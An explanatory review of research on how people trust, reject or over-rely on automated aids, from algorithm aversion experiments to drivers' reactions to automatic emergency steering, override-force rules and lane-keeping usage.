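Dzindolet and colleagues used their photographs of camouflaged soldiers to test whether people refuse good aids only because they misjudge them, in which case accurate performance figures would solve the problem. Participants saw each photograph for about three-quarters of a second and decided whether it contained a soldier before seeing the aid's answer. After 200 photographs, the researchers told some participants how many errors they and the aid had made. Participants then chose whether to use their own decisions or the aid's in ten randomly chosen trials, earning a $0.50 cafeteria coupon for each correct decision.

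Of the participants who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose to rely on their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three mistakes that can lead to such a choice. An operator may not realise that both manual and automated options are available, may misjudge which is better, or may knowingly choose the worse one. Their 2007 paper, *Automation Usage Decisions*, concentrates on the last two, which they call appraisal errors and intent errors. A student who bets on themselves because they wrongly think they missed fewer soldiers than the aid makes an appraisal error. One who knows that the aid did better and still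 bets on themselves makes an intent error.

Appraisal errors and intent errors need different remedies. The 2007 experiment tested performance feedback for the first and scenario-based training for the second. The researchers concluded that intent errors were an important cause of bad choices and that feedback alone would not prevent them.

One cause of intent errors is a wish to beat the machine. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, call this a "John Henry effect", after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. They told operators their own error counts and those of an automated device in detecting targets. Some operators then chose between the device and themselves, and others between the device and another person. Operators who could choose themselves were more likely to reject the device when it was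 the better choice (disuse) and less likely to rely on it when it was the worse one (overreliance).

Some refusals in these experiments were not intent errors. In one experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, about 23% of participants explained their choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves. Some of them may have doubted that the aid's past results would continue, because a count of errors over 200 trials doesn't explain how the aid works or when it fails.

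Evidence is mixed on whether information alone changes behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. By contrast, in a 2008 study of an aid for telling friend from foe in combat, people who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more than people who didn't.

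### When the advice comes first

The timing of advice may also matter. In another experiment, participants saw the aid's answer before giving their own, and Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that they were more prone to overreliance than to disuse. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, a tendency to use an aid's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence.

Their comparison is weaker than it looks. It rests on participants erring about twice as often when the aid was wrong as when it was right, but anyone who uses a good aid sensibly will err more often when it is wrong. A user with a d′ of 1 who makes ideal use of a yes-or-no aid with a d′ of 2 will err in about 88% of the cases in which the aid is wrong and in fewer than 2% of those in which it is right. Whether the participants relied on the aid too much or too little depends on how well they would have done alone.

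The experiments also asked for different kinds of decision. Participants who saw the advice first could consider it separately for each photograph, while those who saw it afterwards had to let the aid answer all ten rewarded trials or none. Someone might be swayed by an aid's answer of "present" on a blurry photograph and still refuse to let it answer for them. An experiment that changed only when participants saw the advice would be needed to show how much of the difference is due to automation bias.

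### After the aid makes a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people respond to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In five experiments, participants made or considered forecasts of outcomes such as how well business school students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and their accuracy, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. All then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or to a human's, which in most of the experiments were their own.

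Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake. This resistance also appeared when the human forecaster was someone else, so it was not just loyalty to their own forecasts.

Yang and colleagues measured how people's trust in an automated aid changed after each of its recommendations. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials in which they had to pick out a picture they had seen before. In each trial they chose a picture, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Its failures changed trust more than its successes did.

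That asymmetry can be rational. A person who believes an aid is right 90% of the time should lower that estimate nine times as much after a failure as they should raise it after a success, because the failure is more surprising. If they believe the aid is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 2.3.

Other patterns in the experiment are harder to justify. A failure reduced trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong, even though the aid's mistake was the same either way. Failures also reduced trust slightly more if the participant had initially been right, and successes raised trust more if the participant had initially been wrong. An aid that confirms what its user already knows therefore gets little credit, although its correct answer is still evidence that it works.

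### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion to Dietvorst and colleagues. Their participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would be. They then received advice described as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their estimates. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

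The researchers measured this movement as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 70 kg, receives advice of 80 kg and settles on 74 kg, the weight given to the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

Several differences in design could account for the conflict:

- **Experience of errors.** Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes before they used its advice. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, aversion was strongest among people who had.
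- **The alternative.** Logg and colleagues mainly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people. When they instead made participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.
- **The commitment.** Moving an estimate from 70 kg to 74 kg leaves a person in charge of the answer. Participants in the 2015 experiments had to stake their pay entirely on one forecaster.

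Whether people have seen errors probably matters most, because Dietvorst and colleagues varied this directly while keeping the choice and the model the same. This explanation also fits Dzindolet and colleagues' finding that people who hadn't yet used their aid had high expectations of automation.

People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's (algorithm appreciation) and still use too little of it (disuse). Participants would do both if they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and the person's 0.3, but would be most accurate giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.7.

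In Logg and colleagues' study, professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The operators of real safety aids are often experienced too, so results from students may overstate how receptive operators are to automated advice.

### Letting people adjust the answer

Algorithm aversion became much weaker when people had some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between their own forecasts of students' standardised test scores and a model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. In a further experiment, allowing only two points worked about as well as allowing ten. Participants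 who could adjust the model's forecasts also made better forecasts overall, because more of them used the model.

This remedy works because the adjustments are small. A person who can move a forecast by only two points can't make it much worse, and apparently still feels involved. The benefit would shrink if people could make large changes, because many would replace good forecasts with their own worse ones.

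But some forms of involvement lower trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked participants to review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in images. Some only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others corrected the boxes. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. In every condition, participants thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same.

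The researchers then repeated the experiment with a system that identified the topic of a text. Participants adjusted the list of words most relevant to the topic. This time, the adjustments had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and participants in every condition thought the system was improving, although it wasn't. Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed because a box is objectively right or wrong, while the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion.

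Designers can't assume that every kind of user control will increase use. Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust a forecast before it counted. In the study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people corrected boxes, which made them attend closely to one mistake after another without getting a better result. However, that study measured trust and perceived accuracy, not use, and a person who trusts a system less may still use it.

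### How far people fall short of ideal use

People can choose to use an aid and still use it poorly. In Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments, participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, either alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time. An ideal user would depend heavily on an aid this accurate, but the participants' results came closest to those of the two least efficient strategies.

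In some of the experiments, the aid gave a graded judgement that showed how sure it was, and in another it gave only "blue" or "orange". Participants performed similarly with both, since more detailed advice doesn't help people who give it too little weight.

Patton, citing Bartlett and McCarley among others, observes that a person and an aid together often perform worse than the aid alone, because people reject correct recommendations. When this happens, and accuracy is the only aim, removing the person would improve the result, even if the person was added as a safeguard. But laboratory aids fail at a known, steady rate, and a person may be needed mainly for failures that nobody anticipated.

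People respond to alarms in a similarly inefficient way. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

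Suppose that 75% of alarms are true, that people cannot tell which ones, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Always responding is right 75% of the time, but responding to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time, because it means ignoring a quarter of the true alarms and responding to three-quarters of the false ones. If only 25% of alarms are true, never responding is right 75% of the time and responding to a random 25% is right 62.5% of the time.

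Matching does more harm when missing a danger is far worse than checking a false alarm. A person who matches would be least likely to respond to alarms about rare dangers, however serious.

Probability matching helps to explain the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has often been false. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which advertising the alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect. This remedy makes sense only if the alarm is trustworthy, since users who learn otherwise will have another reason to ignore it.

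### Adapting advice to trust

Most remedies treat all users alike, although one may trust an aid too little and another too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an AI assistant whose behaviour changed with the user's trust. In one task, lay people answered school science questions. In the other, doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from a list of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems in the same steps:

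1. They gave an answer of their own.
2. They saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer.
3. They learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant.

Doctors who had initially disagreed with the assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

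The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when users' trust was low and reasons why it might be wrong when their trust was high. Across the experiments, this reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice) by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing users to pause before deciding reduced overreliance but not disuse. The researchers found similar benefits when they replaced the simulated assistant with a large language model.

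The result on pauses fits the rest of the evidence. A pause gives trusting users time to notice a mistake, but unlike an explanation, it gives distrustful users no new reason to accept the advice.

The rejection figures need careful interpretation, however. The assistant was right 71% of the time, while the doctors were right 74% of the time without it. A doctor who disagreed with it therefore often had good reason to keep their own answer, even when the assistant turned out to be right. Srinivasan and Thomason count every such case as under-reliance. This standard is stricter than the one for disuse, because a sensible person can't know in advance which advice will be correct. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the method helps, because it doesn't depend on how the errors are labelled.

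The method also requires a measure of the user's trust. In these experiments, users reported their trust after every problem. The researchers also tried to estimate it from users' behaviour, but couldn't reliably identify moments of very low or high trust. Occasional questions about trust might be acceptable to a doctor, but it is hardly practical to ask a driver after every steering correction.

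### Small stakes and real danger

In most of these experiments, participants lost little money by choosing badly. Suppose a student in the coupon experiment expected to be wrong 20% of the time and the aid to be wrong 10% of the time. Over the ten rewarded trials, choosing the aid would earn one extra coupon on average, worth $0.50. A student might knowingly give that up for the satisfaction of being judged on their own work. Srinivasan and Thomason paid both doctors and lay people a bonus of $0.10 for each correct final answer.

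Higher stakes could change these choices in either direction. Some people would presumably give up the pleasure of doing a task themselves if doing so put their life at risk. Others might be less willing to give up control, because an injury caused by the machine seems worse to them than one they caused themselves. People may also fear blame more when the possible harm is greater. A figure such as the 81% who chose their own answers is evidence that people knowingly refuse better aids, but a car maker can't use it to predict how many drivers will do so.

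These experiments also do not reproduce how rare danger is in practice. About half of the photographs contained a soldier, and participants knew to look for one. Yang and colleagues told their participants after every trial whether their final answer was correct, whereas drivers face few emergencies and get little such feedback. Laboratory participants therefore have far more chances to learn when to trust an aid, which makes their poor use of it more worrying. But they also see it fail more often in an hour than many drivers would in a year.

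Dzindolet and colleagues also let participants take as long as they liked to answer after seeing the aid's advice, whereas a driver whose steering wheel suddenly turns may react before forming any judgement about the aid. Researchers can learn little about that reaction from ratings of trust and self-confidence, and they can't ethically expose volunteers to a real collision to observe it.

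## What drivers do when the car steers for them

Most steering aids turn the car by turning the wheel in the driver's hands, using a motor that applies torque, a twisting force, to the steering column. The car turns if the driver's arms are relaxed, but if the driver holds the wheel still, they counter the motor with an equal torque in the other direction and the car continues straight. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) describes this as a continuous scale, from the machine being in control when the driver's grip is very light to the driver being in control when it is firm.

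A driver who tenses up in fright puts the same resistance on the steering motor as one who has spotted a cyclist that the sensors missed. The frightened driver therefore cancels the manoeuvre without deciding to.

### The force needed to override

Vehicle rules deliberately keep these motors weak. Regulation 79, from the United Nations commission that writes vehicle standards for Europe and many other countries (UNECE), allows automatic emergency steering only if the driver can override it with no more than 50 newtons (N) of force, about what it takes to hold up a 5 kg bag. The same limit applies to lane-keeping aids. Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces a test procedure in which a driver lets the car leave its lane until the aid steers back, then steers against the aid while testers record the force.

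The limit exists so that the driver can still steer if the aid is wrong. An early draft therefore required designers to suppress excessive steering torque, but gave no figure. Carmakers wanted something they could measure, and their international association, OICA, proposed objective thresholds in *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). OICA later reported a bench test in which every participant, presumably knowing that the push was coming, agreed that 50 N was easy to handle.

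Under an older text of Regulation 79 on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the driver can override a steering aid at any time "by deliberate action", for example to avoid an unforeseen object. But if overriding the aid takes little enough force on the wheel for a driver to do it deliberately, a driver can also do it by accident.

A newer rule for partial automation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires that the driver can safely override or deactivate the system at any time, and that the system's actions remain controllable given how long the driver may take to react. Limiting the steering output is one of several methods it lists, and it does not put the same emphasis on a single force.

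### Gripping the wheel in an emergency

Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015) tested 40 people in a driving simulator for *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*. On the first drive, the participants faced an inevitable collision and the car steered for them, which they had not been told to expect. Most held the wheel hard or steered against the system, and about half braked. Very few knew afterwards that the car had steered. The researchers liken the reaction to a reflex.

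Before a second drive, they told the same people to hold the wheel loosely, and significantly fewer gripped it hard. So drivers have some control over the reaction. But the participants had already been through the emergency once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of experience. Drivers also seem unlikely to hold the wheel loosely for years in case the car one day needs to steer.

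So few drivers noticed the intervention that asking them whether they had accepted the aid's help would reveal little, even if they answered honestly. Drivers who don't know that the car steered can't report having fought it, and they have no reason to act differently next time.

Fricke and colleagues suggest informing drivers shortly before the car steers. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, tested warnings of this kind on another 40 simulator drivers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The sequence, at 100 km/h on a two-lane rural road, was:

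1. A vehicle appeared 2.1 seconds ahead, too close for braking alone to prevent a collision.
2. At the same moment, some drivers felt two short tugs on the wheel to the left, the direction in which the car was about to steer. Others heard a beep, and others got no warning.
3. About 0.7 seconds later, the car steered left with a torque of up to 9.9 newton metres.

On a second drive, the car steered left for no reason, with traffic coming the other way. Each group had ten drivers.

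| Aid | Avoided the collision | Stayed in lane when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| Steering without warning | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Steering after two tugs | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Steering after a beep | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The tugs did significantly better than the beep when the aid was wrong, perhaps because they showed drivers which way to resist. The evidence is thin, because the difference would no longer have been significant if one more driver in the tug group had left the lane. The three kinds of aid didn't differ significantly in how many collisions they prevented.

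On a steering wheel 38 cm across, a torque of 9.9 newton metres is a force of about 52 N at the rim, close to the UN limit. This was too weak to stop 18 of 30 drivers from crashing, some of whom had held the wheel or steered against the aid, but strong enough that 20 of 30 left their lane when the aid was wrong. Hesse and colleagues conclude that, at least in emergencies like these, designers can't solve the problem by adjusting the torque alone.

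### Disconnecting the steering wheel

If the driver's grip spoils the manoeuvre, one solution is to disconnect the driver's steering for a moment. Software can do this in a car with steer-by-wire, where electronics carry the driver's steering to the road wheels. Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues (2015), in *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance*, tested this with 45 people in a research vehicle on a test track.

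Hesse and colleagues describe the same experiment in more detail. Participants believed they were testing a new steering system. At 50 km/h, a virtual obstacle suddenly blocked half the lane, again too close to avoid by braking alone. One group had no automatic steering. In the second group, a motor turned the steering wheel, but drivers could resist it. In the third group, the car steered itself, and turning the wheel had no effect for half a second. For the next 0.3 seconds, drivers could regain control by steering against the manoeuvre, and after that control returned to them automatically.

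All 15 drivers without automatic steering hit the obstacle, and so did all 15 who had automatic steering but could resist its motor. When the car disconnected the driver's own steering input, 14 of 15 drivers avoided the obstacle.

The researchers then made the car swerve for no reason, at 30 km/h for safety. All 15 drivers who could resist kept the car in its lane, drifting only 17 cm on average. They did so by gripping the wheel, which had also blocked every correct manoeuvre earlier. None of the 15 drivers whose steering was disconnected stayed in the lane, and they drifted 1.8 metres.

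Whether disconnection would save lives therefore depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose that one in ten unwanted swerves ends in a crash, and that these crashes are as bad as the ones the aid is meant to prevent. Disconnecting the driver prevents about 0.93 crashes for each real emergency and causes 0.1 for each false alarm, so it does more harm than good once there are more than about nine false alarms for each real emergency. The collision warning in the earlier example gave ten, even with an excellent sensor, and an aid that takes over the steering needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one that only beeps.

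Disconnection also means that for half a second, the driver only has to decide whether to trust the aid, and their skill with it doesn't matter.

Hesse and colleagues tried to design an override that a startled grip on the wheel would not trigger. In the track experiment, drivers had turned the wheel less than 22 degrees against correct manoeuvres and more than 22 degrees against wrong ones, so in a further simulator study with 57 people, the car ignored the driver's steering until they turned the wheel more than 22 degrees against it. In real emergencies, 37 of the 42 drivers with the aid avoided the collision, compared with none of the 15 without it.

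When the aid was wrong, all 42 drivers turned the wheel far enough to regain control, but they took about 0.7 seconds on average and all left the lane. At 100 km/h, even a half-second reaction would have been too slow. The drivers let the car move about 3 metres sideways when there was an obstacle and less than 2 metres when there wasn't, so they seem to have been judging the manoeuvre, but they couldn't do it in time. Hesse and colleagues doubt whether any driver could control a wrong steering intervention in such an emergency.

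### When the car is already driving

In all these experiments, participants were steering when the aid stepped in. Under conditional automation (SAE Level 3), the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A driver who has already handed over the steering might be expected to leave an emergency to the car.

Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka (2023), in *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)*, tested drivers in a simulator where a Level 3 system steered them away from an imminent collision. Many drivers intervened, and those who did so when the sideways force was particularly high tended to increase the risk. At that point, a small change in steering can greatly change where the car goes.

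Researchers at Virginia Tech and Ford got a very different result in *Do you trust me?* (2023). Their 36 participants spent about two hours on public roads in a car that appeared to switch between partial and conditional automation, while an experimenter in the back seat was actually steering. Then, on a closed track at 45 mph (about 70 km/h), a cardboard box came into view from behind the car in front, and the test car either braked or swerved to avoid it.

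Only two of the 34 drivers with usable video intervened. Both pressed the brake and stayed safe. Another nine reached for the controls without using them. Most drivers looked towards the obstacle and let the car deal with it.

| Study | Setting | Who was steering beforehand | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fricke and colleagues | Simulator | The participant | Most gripped the wheel or steered against the aid |
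| Heesen and colleagues, wheel connected | Real car on a track | The participant | All hit the obstacle; they braked and did not steer round it |
| Homma and colleagues | Simulator | The car | Many intervened |
| *Do you trust me?* | Real car on a track | The car, as participants saw it | Nearly all let it act |

The use of simulators can't explain the whole pattern, because Heesen and colleagues used a real car and their drivers still kept the aid from working. The level of automation can't fully explain it either, because many of Homma and colleagues' drivers intervened even though they had handed over the steering.

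Two other differences probably matter more. One is that the Virginia Tech participants were allowed to take their hands off the wheel. When they did, the wheel could turn freely. A startled driver who isn't holding the wheel has to reach for it before intervening, which leaves time to see that the car is handling the situation.

The other factor is how harsh the manoeuvre was. The Virginia Tech car braked and swerved at about 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the force of gravity, well within its handling limits. The researchers contrast this with a simulator study of more critical braking, in which drivers intervened 16% to 26% of the time. None of these experiments varied the drivers' grip and the harshness of the manoeuvre separately, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

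The Virginia Tech participants also knew that the person behind them had a second set of controls and could take over, so they may have been trusting that person. The researchers infer from the drivers' inaction that the drivers trusted the automation, but they didn't ask the drivers, and they acknowledge that the people in the back seat may have affected the result.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

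Leaving an emergency to the car is sensible only if the car will act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when it doesn't. In three test-track experiments, 106 people spent 30 minutes supervising a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. In the two experiments where the test car did nothing to avoid the object, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit it while looking straight at it.

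The researchers had told the drivers that the system might not respond to objects in the lane and that the driver had to intervene. Of the 76 drivers, 60 had also received detailed classroom training. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of those 76 drivers again in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The object first became visible about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the vehicle in front, and reappeared with about 3 seconds left. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and a third never put their hands on the wheel.

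Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference, as nine of the 30 with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. The kind of object didn't matter much either. The crash rate was 27% for the car, actually an inflatable one, and 28% for the rubbish bag, so the drivers who crashed can't all have thought the object was harmless.

Trust was much more closely linked to crashing. All 21 drivers who crashed said they had trusted the automation to handle the situation, as did 25 of those who didn't crash. The 26 low-trust drivers, none of whom crashed, began steering a median of 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to act let an obstacle appear larger before they respond.

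As in Patton's experiment, however, the researchers asked about trust only after the event, so the outcome may have influenced the answers. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. Still, the delayed steering, which was measured from video and vehicle data, fits what the drivers said.

These drivers had been told a fact about the system, but then watching it drive well for half an hour seems to have influenced them more. They could truthfully have said beforehand that they would watch the road, but it mattered more whether they would recognise that the car was not going to act.

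UNECE's rule for partial automation requires the system to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road or both. In the same document, UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind has disengaged. The drivers in Sweden who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle would have passed an eye check, and some would also have passed a hand check.

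Drivers who take over late may also steer badly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those who had been using automatic steering swung further sideways and left themselves less time before a collision than those who had been steering all along. This may be because people normally steer where they look, and automatic steering interrupts that link.

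### Driving faster with guidance

Drivers can also accept a steering aid, use it competently and trade the extra safety for something else, such as speed. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. Melman and colleagues tested for it with continuous steering guidance, which gently turns the wheel towards the centre of the lane throughout the drive. Most earlier experiments with such guidance kept the car's speed fixed, so they could not show whether drivers would speed up.

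Twenty-four people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a curved lane only 2.2 metres wide, with cones on both sides. The researchers asked them to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible. Each person drove without guidance and with three versions of it:

- **Continuous guidance** predicted the car's position and direction 0.7 seconds ahead, and applied more torque the further these were from ideal.
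- **Fading guidance** was identical up to 125 km/h, then weakened until it disappeared at 130 km/h.
- **Edge guidance** did nothing until the predicted position was more than 20 cm from the centre of the lane.

| | No guidance | Continuous | Fading | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

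With continuous guidance, drivers went more than 7 km/h faster, so their cars would carry about 15% more energy into a crash. They also spent less than half as much time outside the lane. Whether they were safer overall depends on how often drivers on such a road meet dangers that lane-keeping doesn't prevent, such as a stopped car round a bend.

The two other versions kept most of the improvement in lane-keeping without a significant rise in speed. Drivers found the fading version as easy as the continuous one, and their satisfaction with the three versions didn't differ significantly. So drivers seem to accept an aid that withdraws its help when they drive too fast about as readily as one that always helps, at least in a simulator.

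An earlier study found no effect on speed, but it compared two separate groups of drivers, and Melman and colleagues think it may have been too small to detect one. Their own experiment made an effect easier to find because drivers could see how much the guidance was helping, from the narrow lane and a red dot that appeared on the screen at every cone strike. On an ordinary road, drivers might notice the help less and speed up less.

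### Sharing the steering

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, distinguish two ways of dividing a task between a person and a machine. In traded control they take turns, as when a driver switches on partial automation and later takes over again. In shared control both work on the same task at once, as when guidance and driver turn the wheel together. Disconnecting the driver for half a second is a very short trade.

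The paper presents a debate between shared control, where the driver and the car steer together, and traded control, where only one of them is in control at a time. The case for shared control is that drivers who keep steering stay involved and can catch the machine's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits, even though improving average performance isn't the aim. The case for traded control is that it is a more promising way to improve road safety. An earlier paper by de Winter and Dodou had found only small performance gains from shared control. Automatic emergency braking is a form of traded control because it takes over without asking the driver.

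They end by agreeing that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. The steering experiments fit this fairly well. A driver who has had nothing to do for 30 minutes on a quiet track is in a poor position to notice a rubbish bag. A driver who is still steering may resist the car when it swerves correctly, but can also stop it when it swerves wrongly. Cooperative steering keeps drivers partly involved in this way under partial automation, provided owners realise that they can steer along with the system.

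Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested a more elaborate form of sharing at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute. Their safety filter takes the driver's steering and pedal inputs and sends the car the safe action closest to them. The software learned to estimate a safety margin through millions of steps of trial and error in a racing simulator. The margin falls to zero when the car is about to reach a point where it can no longer avoid leaving the track or hitting another car.

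A conventional filter steps in only when the margin reaches zero. The new filter limits how fast the margin can shrink. In outline, its rule is

next margin ≥ (1 − α) × current margin

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, for example, a margin of 10 may fall to 9 in one step, but a margin of 1 may fall only to 0.9. Far from danger, the driver can do almost anything. Closer to it, the filter permits less and less, and it chooses whichever permitted action is closest to what the driver is doing.

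In the user study, 83 people drove the racing simulator for ten minutes with the new filter, the conventional one or no filter. They knew only that an AI system might help them. Drivers with the new filter almost never collided or left the track, and did so significantly less often than drivers without a filter. The two filters didn't differ significantly in safety.

Drivers felt significantly more in control with the new filter than with the conventional one, and found the drive smoother and more satisfying. The new filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of the session compared with 19.7%, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. An organisation that chose the filter that intervened less often would have picked the one drivers liked less.

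Drivers with the new filter didn't feel significantly less in control than those with no filter. But with only 25 to 29 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss of perceived control. The participants were also playing a game, so they were in no physical danger and felt no forces from the car's motion.

The filter changes the driver's commands before they reach the car, so a startled driver who grips the wheel harder doesn't cancel a correction. For the same reason, a driver can't overpower the filter when it is wrong. The experiment didn't test deliberate false interventions like those that Heesen and colleagues' disconnected drivers failed to overcome. A version for public roads would need to let the driver override it, and its designers would again have to distinguish an intentional override from a startled reaction.

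Oh and colleagues also warn that prolonged use could make drivers over-reliant on the filter and hinder their unaided driving. They propose cues that coach the driver to make the correction before the filter needs to act.

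## Which aids drivers switch off on the road

In the steering experiments, researchers decided whether the aid was on, but in everyday driving the owner usually decides. Researchers can find out what owners chose by checking the car's settings or by asking them. The results of these two methods differ so much that lane-keeping aids can look either popular or widely rejected.

### Settings in cars at the dealership

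Between August and October 2023, trained observers checked 2,384 cars brought in for servicing at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) report in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, written for IIHS, that lane systems were on in 87% of them. These systems warn a driver who drifts, steer the car back, or both. The steering function was on in 76% of the cars that had it, and another 11% of those cars gave only warnings.

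The observers recorded only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car, because a system that turns itself on at every start comes on whether or not the owner wants it.

In a similar inspection in 2016, lane systems were on in only 51% of 983 cars, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017). Part of the rise comes from a different mix of makes, which vary widely:

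| Make | Main lane-departure alert | Any lane function on | Steering function on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | Vibration or sound, as the driver chooses | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo | Vibration | 93% | 89% |
| Ford | Vibration | 78% | 35% |
| Honda | Vibration, then sound | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | Sound | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | Sound | 56% | 46% |

Mazdas and Volvos made up about 60% of the 2023 sample. In the other four makes combined, some lane function was on in 73% of cars and the steering function in 49%. Still, owners seem to have become more accepting. Use of lane systems that can steer rose in Fords, Hondas and Volvos, the three makes with enough cars in both inspections to compare.

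Front crash prevention, which warns of a collision ahead or brakes to avoid it, was on in 96% of cars. That figure comes from only 293 cars, because most newer models don't let owners turn the system off permanently. About a third of the 293 were Ford F-150 pickups, and 14% of those had it off. Ford allows this because owners may fix equipment such as a snowplough to the front bumper, so some owners who turned it off probably had a good reason.

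Cox and colleagues also cite an analysis of data recorders from crashed Hondas. Just before the crash, twice as many of these cars had front crash prevention on as had a lane system on.

### Vibration, menus and factory settings

Carmakers have made lane systems "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying", as Cox puts it in IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024).

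The warnings became less annoying mainly because carmakers switched from beeps to vibrations in the steering wheel or seat. Lane warnings go off often in normal driving, partly because many people change lanes without indicating. In 2016, lane warnings were on in 54% of cars that used vibration and 46% of those that used sound. Cox and colleagues describe a large field test in which drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. In 2023, the two makes that still relied mainly on sound, Hyundai and Kia, had the lowest rates of use, though the observers saw only 41 Kias.

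This explanation doesn't fully account for the Ford results. Fords warn drivers by vibration, and most owners kept some lane function on, but 42% had the warning on and the steering correction off. Vibration can make the warning more tolerable, but it doesn't change what happens when the car turns the wheel.

Better steering may matter more. Cox and colleagues cite earlier IIHS research in which owners more often left a system on if it steered sooner and prevented more drifts. A system that starts early has more time to correct the car's path gently.

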